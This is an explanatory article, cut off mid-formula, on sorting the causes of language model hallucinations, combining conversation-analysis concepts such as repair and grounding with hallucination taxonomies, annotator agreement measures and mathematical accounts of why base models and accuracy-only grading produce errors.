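# Classifying the Causes of Language Model Hallucinations, and Conversation Analysis of Human-Machine Dialogue

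## What a hallucination is and what a conversational breakdown is

A hallucination is a wrong or unsupported statement that a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, presents as if it were sound. Some researchers use the word more narrowly, for example only for statements that contradict a supplied document. A conversational breakdown is a point where a conversation stops serving the user's purpose, whether or not anyone says so. Hallucinations often cause breakdowns, but a chatbot can also cause one by saying something true that doesn't answer the user's question. It can also get a detail wrong without causing a breakdown, if the detail doesn't matter to the user's purpose.

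Researchers in two fields study these failures. Computer scientists compare a model's output with facts or documents and sort the errors they find. Conversation analysts study recorded talk turn by turn to see how participants make sense of each other and what they do when that goes wrong. Conversation analysis began with a small group of sociologists in California in the 1960s and 1970s, and researchers now apply its methods to typed exchanges with machines.

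### Where an answer comes from

A language model is a large neural network that computes how probable each possible next word or word fragment is, given the text so far. The chatbot picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the reply is complete.

Those probabilities depend partly on the context, which is everything the model can read when it answers, including the developer's instructions, the earlier turns and any documents added by a search system. They also depend on the network's internal numbers, which developers set by training it on a large amount of text. The information a model can produce from training alone is its stored knowledge, which papers call parametric knowledge. Many current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, and those steps become part of the context. The basic procedure doesn't include a separate check that the finished sentence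 is true, though a developer can add one.

### One wrong reply, five causes

Suppose a user types "When does the museum open?" and the assistant replies "At nine," which is the wrong answer for this user. This could happen for several quite different reasons.

| Cause | What happened | What would have helped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misread intent | The user had been reading about a museum still under construction and wanted the opening date. The assistant gave the planned daily hours. | Closer attention to the earlier turns, or a correction from the user |
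| Unnamed museum | The town has two museums. The user meant the maritime museum, which opens at ten. The assistant answered for the art museum. | A question back: "Which museum?" |
| Outdated page | A search system put last year's hours into the context. The museum now opens at ten. | A newer page |
| False memory | The context held no page, and the model produced a wrong hour from stored knowledge. | A supplied page, or "I don't know" |
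| Slip of reasoning | According to a current page in the context, the museum opens an hour after the park gates, which open at nine. The assistant gave the hour for the gates. | Written-out steps, or a check of the sum |

An intent mismatch occurs when the model misreads the user's intent and answers a different request from the one the user meant. The unnamed museum is an example of underspecification, where the request leaves out information needed to determine the right answer. A faithfulness error is output that departs from the instruction or the supplied material. The reply based on the outdated page is a factuality error but not a faithfulness error, because it matches its context but is false about the world. The mistake about the park gates is both kinds of error. The reply about daily hours may be entirely true, so checking facts may not find every failure.

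The cause matters because a remedy for one does little for another. If an assistant mistakes a question about a date for a question about hours, a better search system will only find it a better page of daily hours. If the only problem is an outdated page, asking "Which museum?" wastes the user's time, and retraining the model does not update the page. A real case can also have more than one cause. For example, an assistant may assume the user means the art museum without asking, then give the wrong hours from memory.

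The text is identical in all five cases, so counting wrong answers doesn't help anyone choose a remedy. Someone has to inspect the context, change it to see whether the reply changes, or find out from the user what the question meant. Sometimes the user's next turn is enough to identify the cause.

### Turns, trouble sources and repair

A turn is one participant's contribution before another takes over. "When does the museum open?" is a turn and "At nine" is the next one. *Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn Taking for Conversation* (Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, 1974) describes how both parties shape a turn in speech. Speakers talk so that listeners can foresee where the turn might end, and listeners affect its length by coming in or holding back. Typed chat loses most of this, because the user's turn ends when the user presses send and nobody can ask "which one?" halfway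 through.

The vocabulary for trouble in conversation comes from a 1977 article by Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, based on many tapes of everyday talk. They preferred "repair" to "correction" because the people on the tapes often repaired things that were not wrong and let real mistakes go. One speaker changed "the bell" to "the doorbell", though there was no audible reason to. When a cosmetics saleswoman said "which is the newest fragrances", her customer just said "uh huh".

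A trouble source is whatever a repair addresses, and Schegloff and colleagues concluded that anything can in principle become one. If the assistant asks "Which museum?", the word "museum" is the trouble source, although the user made no mistake. If the assistant falsely says "At nine" and neither participant treats it as a trouble source, it is still a hallucination and quite possibly a breakdown, but an analyst who looks only for repair will miss it.

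Repair is how participants in a conversation signal and fix problems of speaking, hearing or understanding. One person may signal the problem and another fix it. In "When does the museum, I mean the maritime museum, open?" the speaker does both, so the repair is self-initiated. If the assistant asks "Which museum?" and the user answers "The maritime one", the repair is other-initiated, though the user still supplies the fix. Schegloff and colleagues found that listeners mostly use their turn only to point out the problem and leave the speaker to fix it, even when they plainly know the answer.

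Listeners can show more or less precisely which part of a turn gave them trouble. "Huh?" gives almost no indication, "Where?" identifies the kind of word, "The what?" narrows it further, "The museum?" repeats the item, and "You mean the maritime museum?" offers a complete understanding for the speaker to confirm. On the tapes, people sometimes broke off a less precise form and replaced it with a more precise one. Self-repair within a turn is by far the most common kind of repair in speech, but it leaves little trace in a chat log because users can delete and retype before they send.

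Analysts also classify repair by position, counting from the turn that contains the trouble source. In second-position repair, the recipient raises the problem instead of answering, for example by asking "Which museum?" In third-position repair, the recipient notices no problem and answers, but the answer shows the first speaker that the recipient misunderstood, and the first speaker corrects the misunderstanding. Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, gives a case from a Civil Defense headquarters. A press officer asked the chief engineer which ones were closed and which were open. He started pointing out shelters, and she told him she meant the roads.

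In such repairs, the speaker usually opens with "no", may then reject the mistaken reading, and finally redoes the original turn, most often beginning with "I mean". A user who wanted a date could write, "No, I don't mean the daily hours, I mean when does the new building open?" Schegloff points out that the speaker is repairing their own earlier words, not the other person's, even though the "no" looks like disagreement.

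Chatbot researchers do not always follow this usage. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) asked models mathematics questions and followed each answer with a challenge such as "Are you sure?", which they call a third-position repair initiation. In Schegloff's terms it is closer to other-initiated repair in second position, because the trouble source is the model's answer, not the user's question. The difference matters in practice because "Are you sure?" invites the model to recheck its answer, while a third-position repair such as "No, I mean the new building" requires it to reinterpret the question.

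### The next turn as evidence

Conversation analysts work out what a participant took a question to mean by looking at the next turn. According to Sacks and colleagues, turn-taking obliges participants to display their understanding of earlier talk, which gives analysts a "proof procedure" that does not depend on their own reading of the question. The reply "At nine" treats the user's turn as finished and as a question about the time of day. With a machine, this method shows how the reply treated the question, but not what went on inside the network.

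A user who wanted an opening date will see the mismatch at once and can fix it with third-position repair. The other four causes produce no visible mismatch. Someone with the maritime museum in mind will take "At nine" as that museum's opening hour, because they expected an hour. Schegloff calls third-position repair "the last structurally provided defense of intersubjectivity", meaning the participants' shared understanding of what is going on. It depends on a visible misunderstanding, so it can't help in these four cases.

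People have the same difficulty with each other. In *Repair*, Albert and de Ruiter (2018) describe how participants treat the absence of any sign of misunderstanding as enough to carry on, even if they later turn out to have different accounts of the conversation. A smooth transcript is therefore weak evidence that the participants understood each other.

*Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (Bensen, 2026) describes a breakdown between a user and a chatbot. The user wrote that they would one day rebuild and unify a software framework, but needed a way out of the current mess today. The model replied "Got it" and then listed the plan to unify later among the things to abandon. Because the reply opened like agreement, nothing prompted a repair. Bensen showed the exchange to models from ten families, and none identified the reversal without help. The study shows that this pattern can occur,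 but it is weak evidence of how often, since the case came from Bensen's own sessions, Bensen was the only rater, and the prompts changed along the way.

### Grounding

Grounding means establishing that something said has been understood well enough to go on. (Engineers also use the word to mean tying an answer to source documents.) Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, split each contribution into a presentation, where one person offers an utterance, and an acceptance, where the other gives evidence of having understood it. In their example, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she answer "no". On their account, Alan had not yet succeeded in asking his question when he first spoke it.

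Both parties need to believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", so "the museum" may be specific enough for someone who is idly curious but not for a teacher booking coaches. Evidence of understanding can be an acknowledgement such as "uh huh", an appropriate next turn, or continued attention, which in person shows in things like eye gaze. Typed chat has no gaze or nods, so nearly all the evidence has to come from the wording of the next turn.

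An assistant can make a hidden assumption visible by stating it in the reply. If it says "The art museum opens at nine", the user who meant the maritime museum can object straight away. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models seldom do this unprompted. The study put 142 factual questions to five models, each question once in full and once with its main referent removed, so that a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" A text search of the 471 replies that attempted to answer a stripped question found only 27 that stated an assumed referent or noted the missing context.

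### Coding schemes and Cohen's kappa

Counting failures across thousands of chats requires a coding scheme, a fixed set of categories with rules that annotators use to label turns or whole conversations. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) presents one for grounding. In this scheme, "Which museum?" would count as a clarification, "And when does it close?" as a follow-up, and "No, the maritime museum" as a repair. A reply that added ticket prices and a history of the building would be an overresponse. Much of the early disagreement among the annotators concerned clarifications and follow-ups, which can be hard to tell apart. A user who is told "At nine" and asks "Is that on Sundays too?" could be checking what the answer meant or asking for something new.

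Studies define clarification requests differently. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle incomplete tasks, counts a clarification request only if the assistant explicitly asks the user for something the task needs. Neither "There are two museums, so I'm not sure" nor an optional offer of directions qualifies. A request counts even if the assistant carries on without waiting for an answer. Sadi and colleagues instead counted a reply as an answer if it asked a question but also committed to a candidate answer. "Which museum? The art museum opens at nine" is therefore a clarification request under the first scheme but an attempted answer under the second, so the two sets of clarification rates are not directly comparable.

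To see whether a scheme yields repeatable labels, researchers have two people label the same items and measure how often they agree. Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who label at random will agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed share of items on which the annotators agree, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two annotators read 100 replies and mark those that ask for clarification. They both mark the same 15, both leave the same 75 unmarked, and each marks 5 that the other does not. They agree on 90 replies, so Pₒ = 0.90. Each marks 20 replies in total. Two people who each marked 20% of the replies at random would be expected to both mark 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 of them and both leave 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 unmarked, so Pₑ = 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A kappa of 1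 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Correcting for chance can greatly lower an agreement score. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives a table in which two observers agree on 68% of subjects although their ratings are unrelated, so their kappa is zero. The gap can be even wider for rare categories. Artstein describes a text of about 19,000 words and symbols, of which about 200 belong to the phenomenon of interest. If two annotators each marked a completely different 200, they would still agree on about 98% of the text, but their kappa would be slightly below zero. The same problem arises when annotators look for occasional breakdowns in a long chat log.

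It also matters whether researchers calculated agreement before or after the annotators revised their labels. Shaikh and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.71 after their annotators had discussed their disagreements and relabelled the messages. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, the two raters' agreement on one category, how much uncertainty a reply expressed, rose from 0.498 to 1.0 after they reread the definitions and rescored everything. Such figures show that annotators can come to agree on how to read the rules, but they are weaker evidence of how a new annotator would apply the same rules.

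### Agreement is not correctness

Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, treat labels as reliable if annotators can be shown to agree on them. Agreement doesn't show that the labels are valid, meaning correct, because two annotators can make the same mistake.

That happened to Sadi and colleagues, who published the details. Their two raters agreed on whether the answer was correct in 92.5% of 120 shared replies, with a kappa of 0.853. But both raters had marked replies that only asked for missing information as incorrect, when the rulebook put them in a separate category for abstentions. They both made this mistake on all 19 such replies in the shared sample, and each one counted as agreement.

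In an audit, an AI system flagged candidates and the researchers reviewed the decisions, moving 247 replies into the abstention category, 238 of them replies to stripped questions. Apart from four replies that hit a length limit, every abstention in the final results came from this relabelling. Under the original labels, the models appeared never to ask for clarification or decline to answer, although the corrected labels show that they did so on 33.7% of stripped questions. Without this change, the error rate on stripped questions would have been roughly two in three instead of 52%. Sadi and colleagues now recommend comparing the label counts with the rulebook's categories before any analysis, which would have exposed the mistake because the abstention category was almost empty in a study designed to provoke abstentions.

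## Classification schemes and what they sort by

Researchers sort hallucinations in at least three ways. Most schemes sort them by what the output contradicts, such as a supplied document, the user's instruction or the facts. Others sort them by where the error began, such as in the training data or the prompt. A recent scheme sorts them by whether the model answers correctly when someone rewords the question. An error has all of these properties at once, so a single wrong answer, such as "At nine", can have several correct labels, and one label is rarely enough to determine the others.

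### Intrinsic and extrinsic

An influential survey by Ji and colleagues (2023) divided hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source material, and extrinsic ones, which cannot be verified from it. Niimi notes in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) that this distinction was developed mainly for single-task systems, such as article summarisers.

Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, gives examples of intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. An article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. If a summary says the regulator rejected the vaccine, the hallucination is intrinsic. If it says China has started testing a COVID-19 vaccine, the hallucination is extrinsic, because the article doesn't mention such testing. Cao, Dong and Cheung called their 2022 paper on summarisation *Hallucinated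 but Factual!* because an extrinsic hallucination can be true.

The scheme works well for summaries because there is always a source to compare them with. It works less well for a chatbot that answers from stored knowledge. If the assistant correctly says from memory that the museum opens at ten, there is no source to confirm it, so on a literal reading the correct answer is an extrinsic hallucination. Some writers have broadened the term to deal with this. Cossio describes extrinsic hallucinations both as text that the input can neither support nor refute and as text that is inconsistent with the training data. The answer about the museum could meet one of these definitions but not the other.

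### Factuality and faithfulness

A later survey by Huang and colleagues covered general-purpose assistants and separated factuality errors from faithfulness errors, which the older scheme had grouped together.

This is a clear improvement for describing errors, but an experiment by Niimi shows that the labels are only loosely tied to causes. He asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous peer-reviewed journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics. The request was deliberately awkward because the best-known work on these topics mostly appears at conferences. The prompt also told the models to fill in every field, so they couldn't say they didn't know. Twenty students then looked up the records on Google Scholar.

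With reasoning switched off (or, for Gemini, set to minimal), 74.8% of GPT-5.2's records and 66.0% of Gemini's were conference papers or preprints. With reasoning on, these shares fell to 13.2% and 26.0%. But the share of records in which the model relabelled a real paper as a journal article rose from 4.8% to 10.8% for GPT-5.2 and from 6.8% to 12.8% for Gemini. In one case, a model presented a NeurIPS paper as an article in an IEEE journal, with an invented volume and issue. The number of nonexistent papers rose from 20 to 27 of 250 for GPT-5.2, which could easily be chance, and from 15 to 30 for Gemini.

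An accurate citation of a conference paper is a faithfulness error if the user asked for journal articles. Citing the same paper with an invented journal is a factuality error. In both conditions, the papers the models could recall best didn't meet the user's requirement. Reasoning changed how the models handled this problem, and therefore how their errors were labeled. Based on the labels alone, someone might send the first group of errors to a team working on instruction following and the second to a team working on factual knowledge, although letting the models answer "I can't find ten" might have helped with both.

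### The eleven categories of HAD

*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides factuality and faithfulness into 11 finer categories. The detectors trained to recognise them are also called HAD. The museum examples here are invented.

| Group | Category | What is wrong | Museum example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction | Task type inconsistency | The output performs a different kind of task | The user asks for a translation of the museum's notice and gets a summary |
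| Instruction | Task requirement inconsistency | It misses a stated requirement, such as format, length, subject or tone | The user asks for one line and gets three paragraphs |
| Input | Contradiction with input content | It conflicts with the supplied material | The page gives ten and the reply gives nine |
| Input | Baseless information | It adds unsupported material when it should keep to the text | A summary of the page mentions a café that isn't on it |
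| Input | Information omission | It leaves out details when it should be complete | The summary leaves out the Monday closure |
| Internal | Contradiction within output content | It contradicts itself or reasons badly | The reply says the museum closes on Mondays and suggests a Monday visit |
| Internal | Structural incoherence | It is repetitive or disjointed | The reply gives the hours three times |
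| Fact contradiction | Factual recall error | A single fact is wrong because the model failed to recall it | The model misremembers the opening hour |
| Fact contradiction | Factual inference error | It misinterprets, confuses or leaves out parts of the facts | The reply gives the winter hours for July |
| Fact fabrication | Fabricated entity | It invents a person, thing or concept | The reply recommends a museum that doesn't exist |
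| Fact fabrication | Fictional attribution | It makes an unverifiable claim about something real | The reply invents a remark by the museum's director |

The instruction, input and internal groups make up faithfulness, and the two fact groups make up factuality. Most of the definitions describe what a reader could find by comparing texts or looking up facts. But the definition of "factual recall error" includes a cause that a reader can't see in the reply, the model's "inability to accurately recall or access relevant knowledge". If an assistant copies last year's hours from an outdated page, the reply contains a single wrong fact, and an annotator might well choose this category even though the error didn't come from recall.

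The way Xu and colleagues built their data makes the problem worse. They took correct outputs and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to contain an error of a chosen type. They trained detectors on about 90,000 examples and tested them on 2,248 others, half of them free of errors. The larger detector chose the right label 83% of the time. It did much worse on the two categories closest to memory and reasoning, finding 21 of 66 recall errors and 9 of 54 inference errors, and it often marked the errors it missed as correct.

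Xu and colleagues blame the detector's lack of background knowledge. When they gave it Wikipedia passages, its F1 score (which combines how many errors it finds with how often its labels are right) rose from 26.87 to 52.17 for inference errors, but only from 35.90 to 37.84 for recall errors. GPT-4o wrote the recall errors on request, so none resulted from an actual failure of recall. The test therefore measures only whether a detector can recognise text that looks like a recall error.

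The five causes behind "At nine" come out as follows in the schemes that sort by contradiction. Some of the entries are judgement calls.

| Cause | Intrinsic or extrinsic | Factuality or faithfulness | Likely HAD category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misread intent (the user wanted the opening date) | Extrinsic, if no page gives the hours | Faithfulness, if the earlier turns count as part of the request | Task requirement inconsistency, or no error |
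| Unnamed museum (the user meant the maritime museum) | Extrinsic, if no page gives the hours | Factuality or no error, depending on which museum the checker assumes | Factual recall error, or no error |
| Outdated page | Neither | Factuality | Factual recall error or factual inference error |
| False memory | Extrinsic | Factuality | Factual recall error |
| Slip of reasoning (the hour of the park gates) | Intrinsic | Both | Contradiction with input content |

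The label "factual recall error" could cover three of the five cases, although each needs a different remedy. In the case of the misread question, the checker may find no error to label. Some researchers have introduced the term "intent hallucination" for output that departs from what the user was asking for.

### Schemes that sort by origin

Sorting by cause seems natural if the aim is to find causes. Cossio groups causes into data, model and prompt. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) divides them by stage of a model's life into data, training and inference, when the finished model produces an answer. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) groups them into model, data and context.

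These look like nearly the same scheme under different names, but they put the museum errors in different places.

| Cause | Cossio | Lamba and colleagues | Pesaranghader and Li |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misread intent | Model or prompt | Inference | Context |
| Unnamed museum | Prompt | Inference | Context |
| Outdated page | No clear place | No clear place | Context or data |
| False memory | Data or model | Data, training or inference | Data or model |
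| Slip of reasoning | Model | Inference | Model |

Part of the disagreement is about which category a cause belongs in. A chatbot usually picks each next word with some randomness, and an unlucky pick can start an error. Cossio, like Pesaranghader and Li, counts this randomness as a model factor, while Lamba and colleagues count it under inference. A finding that some share of errors "come from the model" would therefore mean different things in different papers.

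A bigger gap is that these schemes have no obvious category for an outdated page that a search system fetches while answering, because "data" in them mostly means training data. Pesaranghader and Li come closest, since they list misleading retrieved documents under context. But in their own worked example, they put outdated external information under what they call the training data tier.

Lamba and colleagues split each cause into a root, a trigger and a manifestation. The root is a lasting weakness, the trigger is the condition that brings it out, and the manifestation is what the reader sees. For example, the root may be biased training data, the trigger a culturally sensitive question, and the manifestation a culturally slanted answer. This explains how a weakness can go unnoticed until a question triggers it, and why more than one stage can contribute to a single error.

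The scheme's root causes are hard to infer from their manifestations. Overfitting, where the model memorises examples instead of learning general patterns, leads to a "confident false continuation". Poor fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a task, leads to "overconfident but incorrect responses". A bias in the network's design leads to "fluent yet factually incorrect text", and a question beyond the training data leads to "highly confident fabricated knowledge". A misremembered "At nine" fits all four descriptions, so we can't tell from it which root cause produced the error.

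The scheme also synthesizes other people's findings without testing them, so it is best read as a list of possible causes. Lamba and colleagues ended up with 30 papers after dropping 58 whose full text they couldn't get.

### Whether each error should get one cause

There is still a decent case for labeling each error with a single cause. Annotators can count single labels and measure how well they agree on them, and engineers can train a detector on them. A company can send each type of error to the people who can fix it. Pesaranghader and Li make part of this case themselves, arguing that retraining a model is an inefficient way to correct an answer based on outdated information when a search system could supply the current figure.

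Even so, they say they do not use their taxonomy "to definitively attribute a single root cause to each error". They treat a warning sign, such as an answer that changes from one attempt to the next, as evidence for one or more probable causes. The operator applies a remedy for the most likely cause and repeats the check that raised the warning. If the error persists, it goes to a different set of checks or to a person.

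One of their examples shows why a warning may not be enough to identify a cause. A model gives the Bank of Canada's policy rate as 4.25%, but a search for the latest figure returns 5.00%. They read the discrepancy as a sign of either outdated knowledge or a failure to base the answer on the search result. These faults are in different parts of the system, but the two numbers would be the same in either case.

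The stronger objection to single labels is that some errors have two causes, as when the assistant assumes the wrong museum and also recalls its hours incorrectly. Asking "Which museum?" would identify the right museum, but the assistant might still recall the hours incorrectly. Supplying the page for the art museum, which the assistant wrongly assumed the user meant, would produce correct hours for the wrong museum. A label that names only one of the causes will therefore lead to a repair that fails. Lamba and colleagues similarly find in the literature that hallucinations rarely come from one isolated mechanism.

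Assigning an error a single cause is easier to defend when a researcher has created the fault. Sadi and colleagues, for example, knew exactly what they had removed from their questions. Nobody has that information about an error from an ordinary chat log, so a label such as "training data" is a guess, and it is more honest to record it as one of several possible causes.

That makes Pesaranghader and Li's approach the better one for real conversations, although the argument for it is mostly logical. Their case study, on extracting data from financial documents, lists fewer hallucinations and better accuracy among the benefits but gives no error rates from before and after. A remedy that works also doesn't prove the cause, because a current page would correct both the outdated page and the false memory. This is a problem for a researcher who wants to know whether the model had the opening hour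 in its stored knowledge, though not for an operator who only wants the right hour.

### Two meanings of "confabulation"

Doctors use "confabulation" for false accounts that patients with memory gaps give without meaning to deceive. Language model researchers have borrowed the word, and two groups have given it different technical meanings.

Farquhar and colleagues (2024), as Niimi summarises their work, use the term for arbitrary answers that change when the same prompt is run several times. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses it for confident wrong answers that persist through every rewording, instruction and sampling setting tried. If any of those changes produces the right answer, the paper calls the error a "semantic illusion". Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers, so unfamiliarity with each other's work alone doesn't explain the difference.

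The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", even though they know it was Noah who took the animals. They have the knowledge but fail to use it. Kim and colleagues think the same thing happens when a model gets a question wrong in one wording and right in another. A plainer name for this is "prompt-sensitive error", and a plainer name for what they call a confabulation is "persistent error".

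To see how the meanings intersect, suppose the museum opens at ten and someone asks the model many times, in different wordings, when it opens. The model has no page to consult.

- If it says "nine" every time, this is a confabulation for Kim and colleagues but not for Farquhar and colleagues. Their detection method looks for disagreement in meaning between samples, so it can't catch an error like this one.
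- If it says "nine", then "half past eight", then "eleven", and never "ten", it is a confabulation in both senses.
- If the hours vary and "ten" turns up now and then, it is a confabulation for Farquhar and colleagues and a semantic illusion for Kim and colleagues.

A reader who sees that a method "detects confabulations" therefore needs to check what the paper means by the word, because the method might miss the errors that another paper calls confabulations. Choosing a different word may not help much. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication", but Niimi already uses that word more narrowly, for references to papers that don't exist.

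Both definitions describe how answers vary when someone asks again, rather than naming a cause as "outdated page" does. Kim and colleagues infer from this pattern that a persistent error probably means the model lacks the knowledge or can't access it, but that inference depends on which rewordings they tried.

### What papers on hallucination define and test

Kim and colleagues also looked at how the field uses the term "hallucination". They collected the 91 text-based papers with the word in their titles from five leading conferences on machine learning and language processing (ICML, NeurIPS, ICLR, ACL and EMNLP) between 2021 and 2025.

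Only 32 of these, or 35%, define a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Another 36 count any factual error, however unsure the model sounds. Another 19 define it as output that is unfaithful to a document or other context, and 4 as output that contradicts itself. A wrong answer such as "I'm not sure, but perhaps nine" is a hallucination if every factual error counts, but not if the error has to be confident. A model that learned to express doubt more often would therefore improve its score if only confident errors counted, but might not if all factual errors did.

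Kim and colleagues then surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors, before showing them any of the team's hypotheses. Of these, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so. Asked which dimensions matter most for sorting hallucinations, 19 chose whether the model lacks the relevant knowledge or misapplies knowledge it has, and 18 chose whether the error arises from the training data or at the moment of answering. Only 41% to 50% chose sensitivity to the prompt, which Kim and colleagues use to define their own categories.

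The surveyed authors mostly want to sort hallucinations by cause, while most of the papers define them by what the output contradicts. The sample of 24 is small, and researchers who agree to answer a survey about categories may care about categories more than most. Still, a result of 23 out of 24 is hard to attribute to chance. Only 4 had made the distinction in their own work, which suggests that the obstacle is practical, since it is much easier to check an answer against a reference than to find out why a model gave it.

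The audit also covers remedies, but only for the 31 papers that define hallucinations as confident or factual errors and treat uncertainty either as distinct from those errors or as a signal for finding them. Kim and colleagues classified 14 of these as needing outside knowledge or retraining to fix the errors, or as able to fix them only partly without it. Most of the 14 never checked whether a different wording, instruction or sampling setting would remove the errors. Kim and colleagues report that these papers make up 11% of all 91, which would be ten, but their paper-by-paper list contains 11.

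Without the filters, 48 papers fall in the group that needed outside knowledge, and 41 of those did no rewording test. "Not tested" also covers papers to which the question didn't apply, so not all 41 are oversights. Many of them study faithfulness to a document, where the model is given the information. Even the 11 include benchmarks such as HalluLens and MedHallu, which researchers built mainly to measure hallucinations.

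The missing test matters for papers that do propose a remedy. A team might see a model get the museum's hours wrong and build a search system to supply them, even though the model would have answered correctly if asked "What time do the doors open?" The search system may still be useful because opening hours change, but the original error would not have shown that the model lacked the information.

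## Mathematical accounts of where errors come from

Two recent mathematical arguments give different causes for wrong answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, argue that training a model on text leads it to produce false statements even if the text contains none, and that the usual tests then reward guessing. They published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) look instead at requests that leave the user's meaning open.

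### From generating statements to judging them

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to match the probabilities of a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues assume that this text is free of errors and ask whether the resulting "base model" would still produce errors. The answer isn't obvious, since a model that only recited its training text would make no errors, and neither would one that always output "I don't know".

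Their method is to turn the model into a judge. Suppose there are v valid texts and e erroneous ones. Half the items in a test are valid texts, drawn with the same probabilities as the training data, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The judge accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/e. If m is the share of test items that the judge gets wrong, and err is the probability that the model generates an erroneous text, then

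err ≥ 2m − v/e − δ

Here δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted texts and their total probability in the distribution that produced the training data.

The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. One kind is accepting an erroneous text. Each erroneous text makes up 1/(2e) of the test, and the judge accepts it only if the model generates it with probability above 1/e. Accepting it therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to m.

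The texts that the judge rejects have a total probability of q in the training source. Only valid texts have any probability there, so the wrongly rejected ones make up q/2 of the test. The model gives the rejected texts a total probability within δ of q. At most v/e of this falls on valid texts, because there are v of them and each has a probability of at most 1/e, so at least q − δ − v/e falls on errors. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

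For example, suppose the only texts are 365 statements, each giving a different birthday for the same person, whom the training data never mentions. A model with no information about the date gives each statement a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The judge therefore rejects every statement and misclassifies the valid half of the test, so m = 1/2. Since it accepts nothing, δ = 0. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is also how often this model names a wrong date.

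Under the bound, a model can avoid errors if δ is large. A model that always answers "I don't know" has a large δ, but it matches the training text very badly. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because if the accepted texts had too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities would improve the model's fit. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, which roughly means that the model's probabilities match actual frequencies. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A system that combined a question-and-answer database with a calculator, and answered "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate.

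### Facts seen once

Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from other words, but one person's birthday can't be worked out from other people's. For facts like this, Kalai and colleagues prove a more specific bound. They assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and that there is only one way to write it. With probability of at least 99%,

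err ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question appears exactly once with an answer, and w is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

The share of facts that appear only once in the training data matters because it estimates how much is missing from that data. The estimate is an old idea of Alan Turing's. If many of the species in a naturalist's sample turned up only once, there are probably many more still to find. A calibrated model has to assign about the right amount of probability to facts missing from its training data, and nearly all of that probability falls on wrong answers. The model may well have memorised the facts that appeared once.

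Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, base models should get at least 20% wrong. That figure ignores the smaller terms in their bound. With 100 million training examples, 364 wrong dates per person and δ = 0, the full bound is about 18%. They also prove that some calibrated method would err at most about 20% of the time in this case, so the bound is close to the best possible.

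In controlled simulations, Miao and Kearns (2025, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*) found that hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen only once in training. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the models less calibrated and in some cases halved the hallucination rate. These results support both the role of rare facts and the trade-off between hallucination and calibration.

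The result builds on Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), which did not include prompts or "I don't know" responses. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier framework treats anything the source of the documents could produce as a fact. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement that Wikipedia lacks, even a true one. The newer papers avoid this problem by taking the set of errors as given. Their theorem therefore holds under several definitions of hallucination, but it doesn't help choose between them.

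Rare facts are only one source of error. Authors and publishers usually mention a book or article in many places, so the bound for rare facts predicts few invented references, but models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is worse than a database at storing titles. The general bound covers these errors, because a model that represents something badly will also be bad at distinguishing correct statements about it from incorrect ones. Their other examples include errors copied from training text, prompts unlike the training data, and letter counting. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted one.

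### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Developers train base models further, partly to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests work against this by rewarding guesses. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, any answer with a chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. An answer with a 10% chance of being right, for example, earns 0.1 points on average.

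A penalty changes this. Suppose a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining still earns 0. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p)L

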